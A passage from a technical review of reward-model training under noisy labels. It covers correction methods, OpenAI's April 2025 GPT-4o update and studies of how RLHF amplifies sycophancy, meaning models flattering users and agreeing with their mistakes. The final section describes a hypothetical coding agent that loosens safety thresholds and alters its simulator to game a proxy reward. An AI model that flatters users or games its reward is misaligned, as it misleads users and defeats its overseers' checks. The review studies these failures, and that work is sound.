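For example, suppose three almost identical answers are labelled good, good and bad, and the reward model gives each a 90 per cent chance of being good. The loss is about 0.1 for each "good" label and 2.3 for the "bad" one. If κ is two-thirds, the method drops the "bad" label. This is correct if the label was a slip, but not if the third answer moved a meeting to 2 PM when the user had asked for 10 AM. Such an error can go undetected because texts that differ in one decisive detail can have very similar representations. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this case, since it bounds the error only on the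 answers that the method keeps.

Pan and colleagues flipped 5 to 20 per cent of the labels in three datasets and tested on unflipped labels. With 20 per cent flipped, correcting the loss raised the share of variance in the test labels that the scores explained (R²) from 0.64 with ordinary training to 0.77 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and from 0.09 to 0.31 on HelpSteer.

The gains after policy optimisation were much smaller. The researchers trained policies with GRPO and had DeepSeek-V3 judge whether the policies replied safely to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe replies rose from 72.7 to 74.5 per cent on HarmBench, from 21.7 to 26.8 on FFT and from 65.8 to 68.4 on DAN. The HarmBench test had 2,000 prompts, so the difference there is only about 1.3 standard errors if the two sets of replies are treated as independent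 samples.

### A separate flip rate for every answer

CleanRM keeps all the labels and corrects each one by its own flip rate. It assumes that the developer has a small set of correct labels, 5 per cent of the training data in the main experiments. It also needs both good and bad examples among the correctly labelled answers that resemble each noisy one. The procedure has four steps:

1. A network predicts two error rates for each answer x: μ(x), the chance that a good answer gets a "bad" label, and ν(x), the chance of the reverse.
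2. With the label r recorded as 1 or 0, the method computes a corrected label, (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).
3. Optimal transport compares the corrected labels with the known correct ones on similar answers, and training adjusts the network to bring the two closer together.
4. The reward model trains on the corrected loss, using each answer's own rates.

When μ and ν both equal ε, the loss in the last step is the one derived above. Pan and colleagues prove that it is unbiased if the predicted rates are exactly right.

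A small share of correct labels can carry much of the information in a dataset. Suppose 5 per cent of the labels are all correct and 40 per cent of the others are flipped. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule, the correct 5 per cent then carry more information than the remaining 95 per cent. If 25 per cent of the others are flipped, the correct 5 per cent carry about a sixth of the total.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, CleanRM raised R² from 0.65 to 0.80. With one flip rate for all answers, it reached only 0.69, so most of the improvement came from letting the rate vary. In further tests with 5 to 20 per cent noise, R² on this dataset stayed above 0.80. However, these conditions favoured the method, because the researchers chose which labels to flip using the predictions of a reward model trained on the unflipped labels, so a similar network can learn the flip rates from the text.

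Pan and colleagues then trained two policies with GRPO. The table gives the percentage of replies to jailbreak prompts that DeepSeek-V4 Flash judged safe. TrainRef is an earlier method that also uses some correct labels.

| Reward model training | Qwen3-8B: HarmBench | Qwen3-8B: FFT | Qwen3-8B: DAN | Llama 3.1 8B: HarmBench | Llama 3.1 8B: FFT | Llama 3.1 8B: DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5 | 28.7 | 59.5 | 52.2 | 39.9 | 46.3 |
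| SelectiveRM | 72.7 | 43.2 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 54.4 | 53.1 |
| TrainRef | 74.9 | 44.3 | 67.8 | 66.7 | 55.9 | 54.0 |
| CleanRM | 79.4 | 51.5 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 58.2 | 57.5 |

In the fairest comparison, with TrainRef, CleanRM leads by 2 to 7 points. But a policy that refused every request would score 100 per cent, so the table can't show whether the answers also became less useful. These experiments also don't test resistance to over-optimisation, because SelectiveRM and CleanRM both stopped policy training after 20 steps, partly to avoid over-optimisation.

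### A reward built from a few features

Duan and colleagues neither estimate flip rates nor change any labels. They assume that a small number of features account for answer quality, and they build the reward as

r(x, y) = Σₖ θₖ(x, y) · Φₖ,

where θₖ measures how strongly feature k is present in an answer and Φₖ is the weight of that feature for all answers. None of these numbers can be negative. The model treats them as uncertain and learns a probability distribution for each. Training rewards a good fit to the preference labels and penalises distributions that stray from a prior concentrated near zero. A pattern that recurs in thousands of labels improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty, whereas a pattern that would explain only a few flipped labels usually does not.

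This reward model ranked answers more accurately than an ordinary one when 10 to 40 per cent of the 40,000 training labels were flipped. With 40 per cent flipped, it was roughly as accurate as an ordinary model trained with 10 to 20 per cent flipped. It also relied less on length. On a set of hard pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer, the correlation between score and length was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model.

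The policy experiments used no added noise. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the starting policies, but the printed averages for the starting policies don't match their individual benchmark scores. Recalculated from those scores, the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. More than half of the larger gain comes from a single trivia benchmark. The new method scores 7.4 points higher in one case, and 0.5 points lower in the other, than policies trained with what appears to be the original version of the same reward model.

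Direct comparisons of answers are more encouraging. GPT-4.1 preferred the first policy's answers to those of its starting model on 50 per cent of prompts and the starting model's on 22 per cent, with the rest tied. Two human experts who judged 50 pairs preferred the policy's answers 51 per cent of the time and the starting model's 31 per cent. Neither test included a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, so some of the improvement may come from PPO alone.

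### How much noise ordinary training can tolerate

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, asked when correction is needed at all. They analysed DPO and related losses after a limited number of training steps. In their model, each example is a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and the two kinds of example, which call for opposite preferences, form two clusters. The number γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated, d is the number of dimensions and N is the number of labels. If the clusters also point in sufficiently different directions, then with high probability the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

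c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) ),

where c is a constant, as long as the flip rate stays below

½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) ).

The first formula does not include the flip rate, so for well-separated data, accuracy can hold up until the flip rate is close to one half. Adding labels moves the point where accuracy fails closer to one half, and going from 1,000 labels to 100,000 shrinks the gap by a factor of about eight. For data that are harder to separate, the number of labels required grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² also arises with the corrected loss.

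The guarantee depends heavily on γ. With 512 dimensions, the exponential is about 10⁻¹⁵ when γ = 1 and 0.47 when γ = 1/8. At the smaller value of γ, the bound is nearly vacuous.

Im and Li tested the prediction by training Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether statements fitted a given persona, with 0 to 50 per cent of the labels flipped. The model stayed accurate at higher flip rates for the persona whose positive and negative statements were further apart in its internal representation. This may help explain why Shen and colleagues found little loss of accuracy until 30 to 40 per cent of labels were flipped. However, the theory covers only the ranking of fixed answers, so it does not apply to a policy that generates new ones.

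### Random flips and real annotators

Random flips are a fair model of slips and careless clicking, which enough labels can average out. But annotators' errors often depend on the content of the answers, and then the corrected loss can do harm. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators choose the worse answer because it sounds more confident. A correction for 25 per cent random flips doubles the distance from 50 per cent, so the loss treats the preference for the worse answer as 70 per cent. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold with the average flip rate when rates differ between examples, but the average doesn't show whether errors are systematic, and systematic errors can do much more damage than the same number of random flips.

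The tests also treat the original labels as correct, so they miss any mistakes the original annotators shared. Pan and colleagues chose datasets in which Cleanlab flagged few labels, and Im and Li avoided HH-RLHF because it was already too noisy to serve as a clean starting point. The relabelling experiment in *Secrets of RLHF* is more informative here because it dealt with errors annotators had actually made.

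CleanRM's correct labels are similarly idealised, because they are just the labels that the researchers left unflipped. A developer would have to get correct labels from experts or from repeated annotation. Even OpenAI's researchers often disagreed with one another, so a single expert's labels would need correcting too.

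## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and errors that do not average out

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The rollout finished the next day, and by Sunday the company could see that something had gone wrong. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

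OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in late April, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail about training and testing.

### What OpenAI changed and what it tested

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Unlike a preference label, each rating applies to a single answer and comes from the person who asked the question.

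OpenAI confirmed that it had added this signal and that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, but it only suspected that the signal had caused the change. In its May account, it gave an "early assessment" that the changes in the update may together have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believed they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports a training run without the new signal, the signal's weight, or a measurement of how much sycophancy rose.

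The evidence about testing is firmer. The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations tracked it. OpenAI launched the update based on the user tests and later called that the wrong decision.

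OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some models before launch, and to favour long-term user satisfaction over immediate reactions.

### A bonus for agreement

A small model shows why more user feedback would not have solved the problem. Take prompts on which the user is mistaken, and write the learned reward of an answer as

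r̂ = q + b·a + e.

Here q is true quality, a is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the user, and e is random error from having a limited number of labels. The coefficient b is the extra reward raters give to agreement for its own sake. Collecting more labels shrinks e towards zero but does not change b.

Suppose the correcting answer is better by 0.3 points and b is 0.5, so raters put the agreeing answer ahead by 0.2. In the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1, the agreeing answer then wins 55 per cent of comparisons. A reward model fitted to this pair alone gives the higher score to whichever answer won more labels. The table shows how often the agreeing answer gets the higher score, with ties split evenly.

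| Labels on the pair | Agreeing answer scores higher, b = 0.5 | Agreeing answer scores higher, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 32% |
| 100 | 84% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | under 0.001% |

Collecting more labels averages out raters' random errors, but it also makes the reward model more certain to learn any bias they share. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random would halve the lead of the answer that agrees with the user, from 10 points to 5, so it would take about four times as many labels to detect the bias with the same certainty. In this narrow sense random noise protects the policy, and removing it helps the optimiser find the bias. An ensemble of reward models would not catch the error, because all its members would learn the same bias.

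The labels produce a learned reward gap of 0.2 in favour of agreeing with the user. If the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability, the optimal policy agrees with the user 88 per cent of the time at λ = 0.1 and 98 per cent at λ = 0.05. True quality on this prompt falls from the first step of optimisation.

Average quality over all prompts can still rise, because the same reward also favours clearer and better-informed answers, and a correction still scores higher wherever it is better by more than b. Scores on an evaluation of general usefulness would then rise while agreement with mistaken users grew. A/B tests would also tend to favour the update, since users who reward agreement when they rate answers for training will presumably reward it in the test as well. OpenAI's good results before launch fit this model, but an update without this fault would be expected to produce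 them too.

In this model, a modest change in weights could also have a visible effect. Suppose the primary signal penalises agreement by 0.2 points, user ratings reward it by 0.6, and training uses a weighted average. With 80 per cent of the weight on the primary signal, agreement lowers the reward by 0.04 points. With 70 per cent, it raises the reward by 0.04. At λ = 0.1, the share of agreeing answers then rises from 40 to 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they fit OpenAI's suspicion that its primary signal had been keeping sycophancy down until other signals weakened its influence.

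### Evidence that raters reward agreement

The best evidence that b is above zero in ordinary preference data predates the incident. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was. A logistic regression fitted to these features correctly predicted the human label for 71.3 per cent of held-out pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

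Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. No single feature moved the probability of winning by more than about 6 points, which sounds harmless. But a probability of 56 per cent corresponds to a reward bonus of log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24, and at λ = 0.1 a bonus of that size multiplies the odds of an answer by 11. (The regression depends on GPT-4's reading of the features, so if GPT-4 misjudged which answers were true, some of the apparent taste for agreement could be a taste for accuracy.)

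In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The terseness of the correction probably raised that figure. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

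Crowdworkers, five for each pair, also usually preferred the explained correction and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs, so flattery cannot explain their choices. More likely, they could not tell which answer was true, as they had no internet access. Raters who lack the same knowledge tend to make the same mistakes, so polling more of them will not help much.

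Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two forms of sycophancy declined: adopting a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the second form increased, as did the tendency to praise texts the user liked. Adding a request for truthful answers to the same reward model's input made best-of-n consistently less sycophantic. The original reward model therefore penalised sycophancy less than it could have, but a positive b in the preference data was not enough to predict whether the policy would become more or less sycophantic.

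### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what does predict it. Their analysis assumes unlimited labels, so random noise plays no part in it. Because the optimal policy reweights answers exponentially by their scores, the odds of an agreeing answer change by the factor

m₁ / m₀,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r̂/λ) over the reference policy's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀.

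Under a strong KL penalty, optimisation makes agreeing answers more common if their average reward is higher than that of correcting answers. Under a weak penalty, the highest-scoring answers matter most, so agreeing answers can become more common even if their average reward is lower. Suppose the rewards of correcting answers are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and those of agreeing answers are normal with mean −0.5 and variance 2. At λ = 2, optimisation lowers the share of agreeing answers from 50 to 47 per cent. At λ = 0.5, it raises the share to 73 per cent, because the best agreeing answers outscore nearly all others. In this example, a developer who checked for sycophancy only after light optimisation would see a slight decrease and miss the increase that stronger optimisation causes.

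Optimisation also need not increase agreement just because raters usually prefer it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the agreeing answer wins 60 per cent of labels in nine pairs out of ten and 1 per cent in the tenth, where it is appalling, the average log-odds are about −0.1. Light optimisation then reduces agreement, even though most raters favour it in most pairs.

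Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Best-of-n made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. Averaging over all prompts would combine these opposite effects, which may partly explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results.

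The paper proposes subtracting λ · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing answers whenever that number is positive. If agreement simply adds a fixed bonus to otherwise identical rewards, the penalty equals the bonus. Among policies no more sycophantic than the reference policy, the corrected reward produces the one closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary training would have produced. The paper does not include a model trained this way. The method would also need a program to detect agreement with false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes too.

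They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because someone with a misconception will tend to favour answers that share it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts. This is a reason to expect a larger b from user ratings than from independent annotators, though nobody has shown that it explains the GPT-4o update.

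Preference training may not be the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 open checkpoints from five model families at successive stages of training. The tendency to abandon a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every model with further training, including those trained only on demonstrations. When the objection named an alternative, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Reweighting alone does not easily explain this, because it changes little in cases where the starting model almost never gives way.

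### The dispute over label noise

Neural networks can learn even when wrong labels far outnumber correct ones. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. It still classified over 90 per cent of test images correctly. However, noisier data required more correct labels. To reach 90 per cent, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

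Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) showed theoretically in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that suitable networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows, provided that errors are spread evenly among the K classes and the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. For two classes the limit is one half, the same as for random flips of preference labels.

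Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the opposing argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A network that learns faithfully from such raters will learn their errors too. Readers of *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a blog dialogue about AI risk, argued over whether the digit experiments count against this. One side asked why biased ratings should do more than slightly reduce performance. The other pointed out that the correct label in those experiments was nearly always the most common one.

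A count of the labels supports the second side. With 100 random labels for every correct one, an image of a 1 gets the label "1" about 11 times in 101 and each wrong label about 10 times, so a network that learns the most common label will still get it right. If two of the 100 random labels are replaced with ones that are always "7", then "7" appears 11.8 times on average and "1" only 10.8 times, and the network will call every 1 a 7. The 98 remaining random labels don't change which label is most common, because on average they add equally to the count for each digit.

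Rolnick and colleagues tested noise that favoured particular wrong digits, and accuracy stayed high until the favoured digit was nearly as common as the correct one. Sceptics of Yudkowsky's argument took this as support for their view, since a bias towards one digit is regular and easy to describe. But accuracy depends only on the classifier's top choice, so it doesn't reveal a bias too small to change that choice. Optimisation against a reward model uses the whole score, so a bonus of 0.24 that rarely changes which of two answers wins can still decide which of a thousand similar answers comes first.

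The participants also discussed experiments in which OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. More capable students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which supports the optimists, but they still copied many when the mistakes were easy to predict. Agreeing with the user seems to be one of these predictable mistakes, since the prompt often includes the user's opinion.

The classification results support the claim that networks can average out random errors given enough data, but they do not bear on errors that most raters share. The studies by Sharma et al. and Shapira et al. support the claim that raters share at least one such error and that reward models learn it. They give much less support to Yudkowsky's further claim that maximising human ratings would be fatal, because the Claude 2 reward model usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, and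 the public reward models gave correcting answers the higher average score on most prompts. The GPT-4o update is weaker evidence than either, since OpenAI never isolated the cause, but users in testing did approve of a flawed update, and the few testers who felt uneasy about it were right.

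## How much improvement a given number of comparisons can support

Even if raters share no bias and make no mistakes, a finite set of comparisons limits how far a policy can improve. Gao and colleagues found laws for how gold reward changes with KL divergence, but no simple rule for the effect of dataset size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes such a rule. If annotators make M comparisons and the policy stays within a KL divergence of K from the reference policy, the largest possible gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M. The researchers proved this for a simplified model and tested the dependence on M experimentally.

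### A pool of answers with random quality

The model replaces text with a large pool of possible answers. The true quality R of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (not the logistic function). Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, regardless of its quality, so p is a crude measure of how well preference data carry over from one prompt to another. Every comparison is useful for every prompt if p = 1, but only about one compared answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt if p = 0.001.

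Annotators compare M pairs, and the choice of pairs does not depend on quality. The reference policy picks a relevant answer without any information about quality, so its answers average μ. The trained policy can make any use of the labels. Its gain Δ is the average quality of its answers minus μ, and the theorem states that

Δ ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The minimum combines a limit from the KL divergence with a limit from the data.

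To derive the KL limit, recall that the optimal policy for a reward r with λ = 1 reweights each answer by exp(r). Its expected reward minus its KL divergence equals log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r) under the reference policy. No other policy can do better, so every policy satisfies

E[r] − KL ≤ log Z.

Now take r = t(R − μ), where t is any positive number, and average over the random qualities as well as the policy's choices. The expected reward is then tΔ. Under the reference policy, R − μ is normal with mean 0, so Z is exp(t²σ²/2). Since the KL divergence is at most K, the inequality becomes

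Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This inequality holds for every t, and its right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), so Δ ≤ σ√(2K). Even with a perfect reward model, a policy 2 nats from the reference can gain at most 2σ, and one 8 nats away can gain at most 4σ.

The data limit comes from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so its expected quality remains μ. Even a policy with access to the exact quality of every compared answer could do no better than pick the best relevant one, or an uncompared answer if all the compared ones were below average. The resulting gain, G, is either 0 or the value of R − μ for one of the compared answers.

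For any positive t, exp(tG) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over the relevant compared answers, because it equals one of those terms and the others are positive. On average, the total is at most

1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).

The exponential function curves upwards, so exp(t·E[G]) is no larger than the average of exp(tG). Taking logarithms gives

E[G] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

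This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

### What the bound allows

The table shows the largest gain (in units of σ) that the data allow at any KL divergence. The last column gives the gain from a particular way of choosing pairs when the labels are correct and p = 1.

| Comparisons | Upper bound, p = 1 | Upper bound, p = 0.001 | Comparing every pair in a small set |
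|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

With p = 1, the gain is at most about 4.9σ for 100,000 comparisons and about 5.4σ for a million. Raising the limit to 5.9σ would take about 23 million.

The researchers used the design in the last column to prove that policies can come close to the bound. It takes √(2M) answers and compares every pair once, which reveals their complete ranking if the labels are correct. With 100,000 comparisons, annotators can rank 447 answers, and the best of 447 normal draws averages 3.0σ above the mean. As K and p√(2M) grow, the guaranteed gain approaches

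σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(p√(2M)) ) ).

The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so for large M the guarantee is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound.

Part of the remaining difference is because the annotators must fix the pairs in advance. In a knock-out tournament, where only winners go on to further comparisons, 100,000 correct labels are enough to find the best of 100,001 answers, which gives a gain of about 4.4σ. The researchers leave adaptive collection of this kind for future work.

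### How far to optimise

If the KL budget K is below log(1 + 2pM), the policy cannot use all the information the comparisons might provide, but increasing K beyond that point does not raise the bound. The researchers therefore recommend letting K grow in proportion to log(pM), which means adding about 2.3 nats when the number of comparisons increases tenfold.

This advice concerns growth and is much less useful for choosing the value of K. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper bound stops rising at 12.2 nats, but the all-pairs design needs only log 447, or 6.1 nats. Best-of-n reaches 6.1 nats at about 1,200 samples and 12.2 nats at about 540,000. A developer also cannot directly measure p, and at p = 0.001 the upper bound stops rising at 5.3 nats.

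### Where label noise enters

Label noise does not change the upper bound, because the proof gives the policy the exact quality of every compared answer. Noise does lower the guaranteed gain of a real method, by a factor that depends on τ/σ.

The all-pairs design tolerates noise well because each answer is compared many times. The researchers score each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins. With 447 answers, each share averages 446 labels, so noise is likely to reorder only answers of similar quality. By a rough normal approximation, the gain falls from 3.0σ without noise to about 2.9σ at τ = σ, where 27 per cent of labels are wrong, and to about 2.7σ at τ = 5σ, where 44 per cent are wrong.

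The proof guarantees much less than this approximation suggests. At τ = σ, its upper bound on the loss from noise falls below 1σ only when M reaches about 10⁷⁰. For smaller datasets, the theorem relies on a simpler policy that samples two answers and returns the one labelled better. The theorem is therefore of little use for predicting the loss from noise at realistic dataset sizes.

### Why quality levels off in the model

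The model's proxy reward is the posterior mean, the expected quality of an answer given all the labels. Calculating it requires knowing how quality and noise are distributed. A policy that sees only the labels and the prompt has no other information about quality, so the expected quality of the answer it picks is exactly that answer's proxy reward. Averaged over all datasets and prompts,

E[ true quality ] = E[ proxy reward ]

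for every such policy, however strongly it optimises. The policy with the highest proxy reward within a KL budget therefore also has the highest true quality. A larger budget still permits every policy that a smaller one did, so true quality can level off as K grows but cannot fall.

The researchers warn that letting K grow too fast risks over-optimisation, but in their own model it would only waste KL divergence. A decline requires a reward model whose scores are not calibrated in this way. The scores must also rank some worse answers above better ones, because miscalibration can be harmless. For example, doubling every score breaks the equality without changing which policy is best.

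Ordinary reward-model training does not compute a posterior mean. As in the bandit example, the best-fitting gap for a pair with a single label is infinite. With normal quality and τ = σ, the posterior mean of the winner's lead is only about 0.7σ if neither answer appears in another comparison. Remedies such as early stopping and smoothing do not make the scores equal to the posterior mean.

### The experiment

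To test the law, the researchers used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to generate 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They used each answer in only one comparison, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. The 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained each proxy for one pass over its data.

The evaluation used 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. Best-of-n chose among these answers, and the idealised form of reinforcement learning reweighted them exponentially by their proxy scores.

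The researchers then fitted four separate straight lines to the peak gold reward, against √(log M), log M, √M and M, where M is the number of comparisons. Each fit used ten dataset sizes. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n and error-free labels, R² was 0.992 for √(log M), 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The gains therefore slow down far more than they would if peak reward grew in line with √M.

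For the noisy version, they drew each label once from the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1 on the gold model's scores. This changed 33.6 per cent of the 300,000 labels. If quality were normally distributed with the same spread on every prompt, that share would correspond to a noise scale about 1.5 times the spread. The next table gives R² for the idealised reinforcement learning. A low p-value in the last column means that √(log M) predicted the results significantly better than log M, after correction for multiple tests.

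| Proxy parameters | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M | p-value against log M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Error-free | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 | 0.708 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 | 1.000 |
| 4 billion | Error-free | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 | 0.002 |

For the smallest proxy, log M fits as well as the square root of log M, and slightly better when labels are noisy. The square root fits significantly better only for the two larger proxies with error-free labels. The researchers did not train the largest proxy on noisy labels.

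The two curves are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.5 to 3.6, and a linear function of one explains about 99.8 per cent of the variation in the other. The choice of curve matters for extrapolation, however, because from 300,000 to 300 million comparisons log M would grow by 55 per cent and its square root by 24 per cent.

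Noisy labels could still do harm despite the good fit under noise, because R² measures only how closely a curve follows the points. A policy could lose half its gain at every dataset size without changing R². The researchers suspect that the fit is looser with noisy labels because it takes more comparisons for the noise to average out.

### What the fit does not establish

The experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions. In the theorem's model, labels on one answer give no information about another, so a policy gains nothing on answers outside the comparisons. But every test answer in the experiment was new, and all the improvement came from the proxy generalising. The model's pool of answers is therefore at best an analogy for what a reward model learns. The gold scores the researchers inspected were also not normally distributed.

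The experiment also does not test the bound's exact level. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to about 8.0 nats, so the KL limit alone caps the gain at 4.0σ. With p = 1, the data limit reaches that level at about 1,500 comparisons, after which the bound is flat. In the experiment, gold reward kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons, so either p is far below 1 or the proxies fall well short of the bound. The fitted lines also had a free slope and intercept, whereas the theorem specifies both the constant and where p appears.

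The curve is also harder to interpret because it combines the effects of more labels, more varied prompts and longer training. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. They trained in batches of 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. Collecting more labels on the same prompts might help less.

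The experiments used no human labels, so the results leave out any error that raters share. The researchers also did not train a policy. Both methods chose among answers from the reference policy, which had also written the answers in the comparisons, so neither method could produce the unfamiliar text on which reward models tend to fail. The law describes peak rewards, so it applies only if the developer knows when to stop optimising.

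### How much information a safe objective needs

A related calculation in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) concerns how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable system can safely maximise it. The paper considers an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a proxy reward, which is fixed in advance and depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. In one example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator, risking a catastrophic blackout.

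They define catastrophe as an average true reward below a threshold v. Typically, v lies well above what the agent would achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to human preferences, but no higher than what a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the preferences would achieve. Such an ignorant policy is useless but harmless. Let u be the average true reward from pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. To reach v, the proxy must contain at least

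(1/a) · [ v · log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u)) ]

bits of information about the true reward. The number a is the chance that an agent aiming for one specific outcome could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this chance is highest.

The factor 1/a arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose outcomes fall into a million equally large groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The agent picks the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. For this choice to be good on average, the proxy must identify good outcomes across the groups, and information about one group does not help with another.

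With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. An error-free preference label supplies at most 1 bit, so if labels are the only source of information, at least 2.3 million are needed. If each label has a 25 per cent chance of being flipped, it supplies at most 0.19 bits, and the minimum rises to about 12 million labels. In practice, labels are not the only source, because a reward model starts from a network pretrained on human text, which already reflects many preferences. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that a sufficient list might include millions or billions of outcomes.

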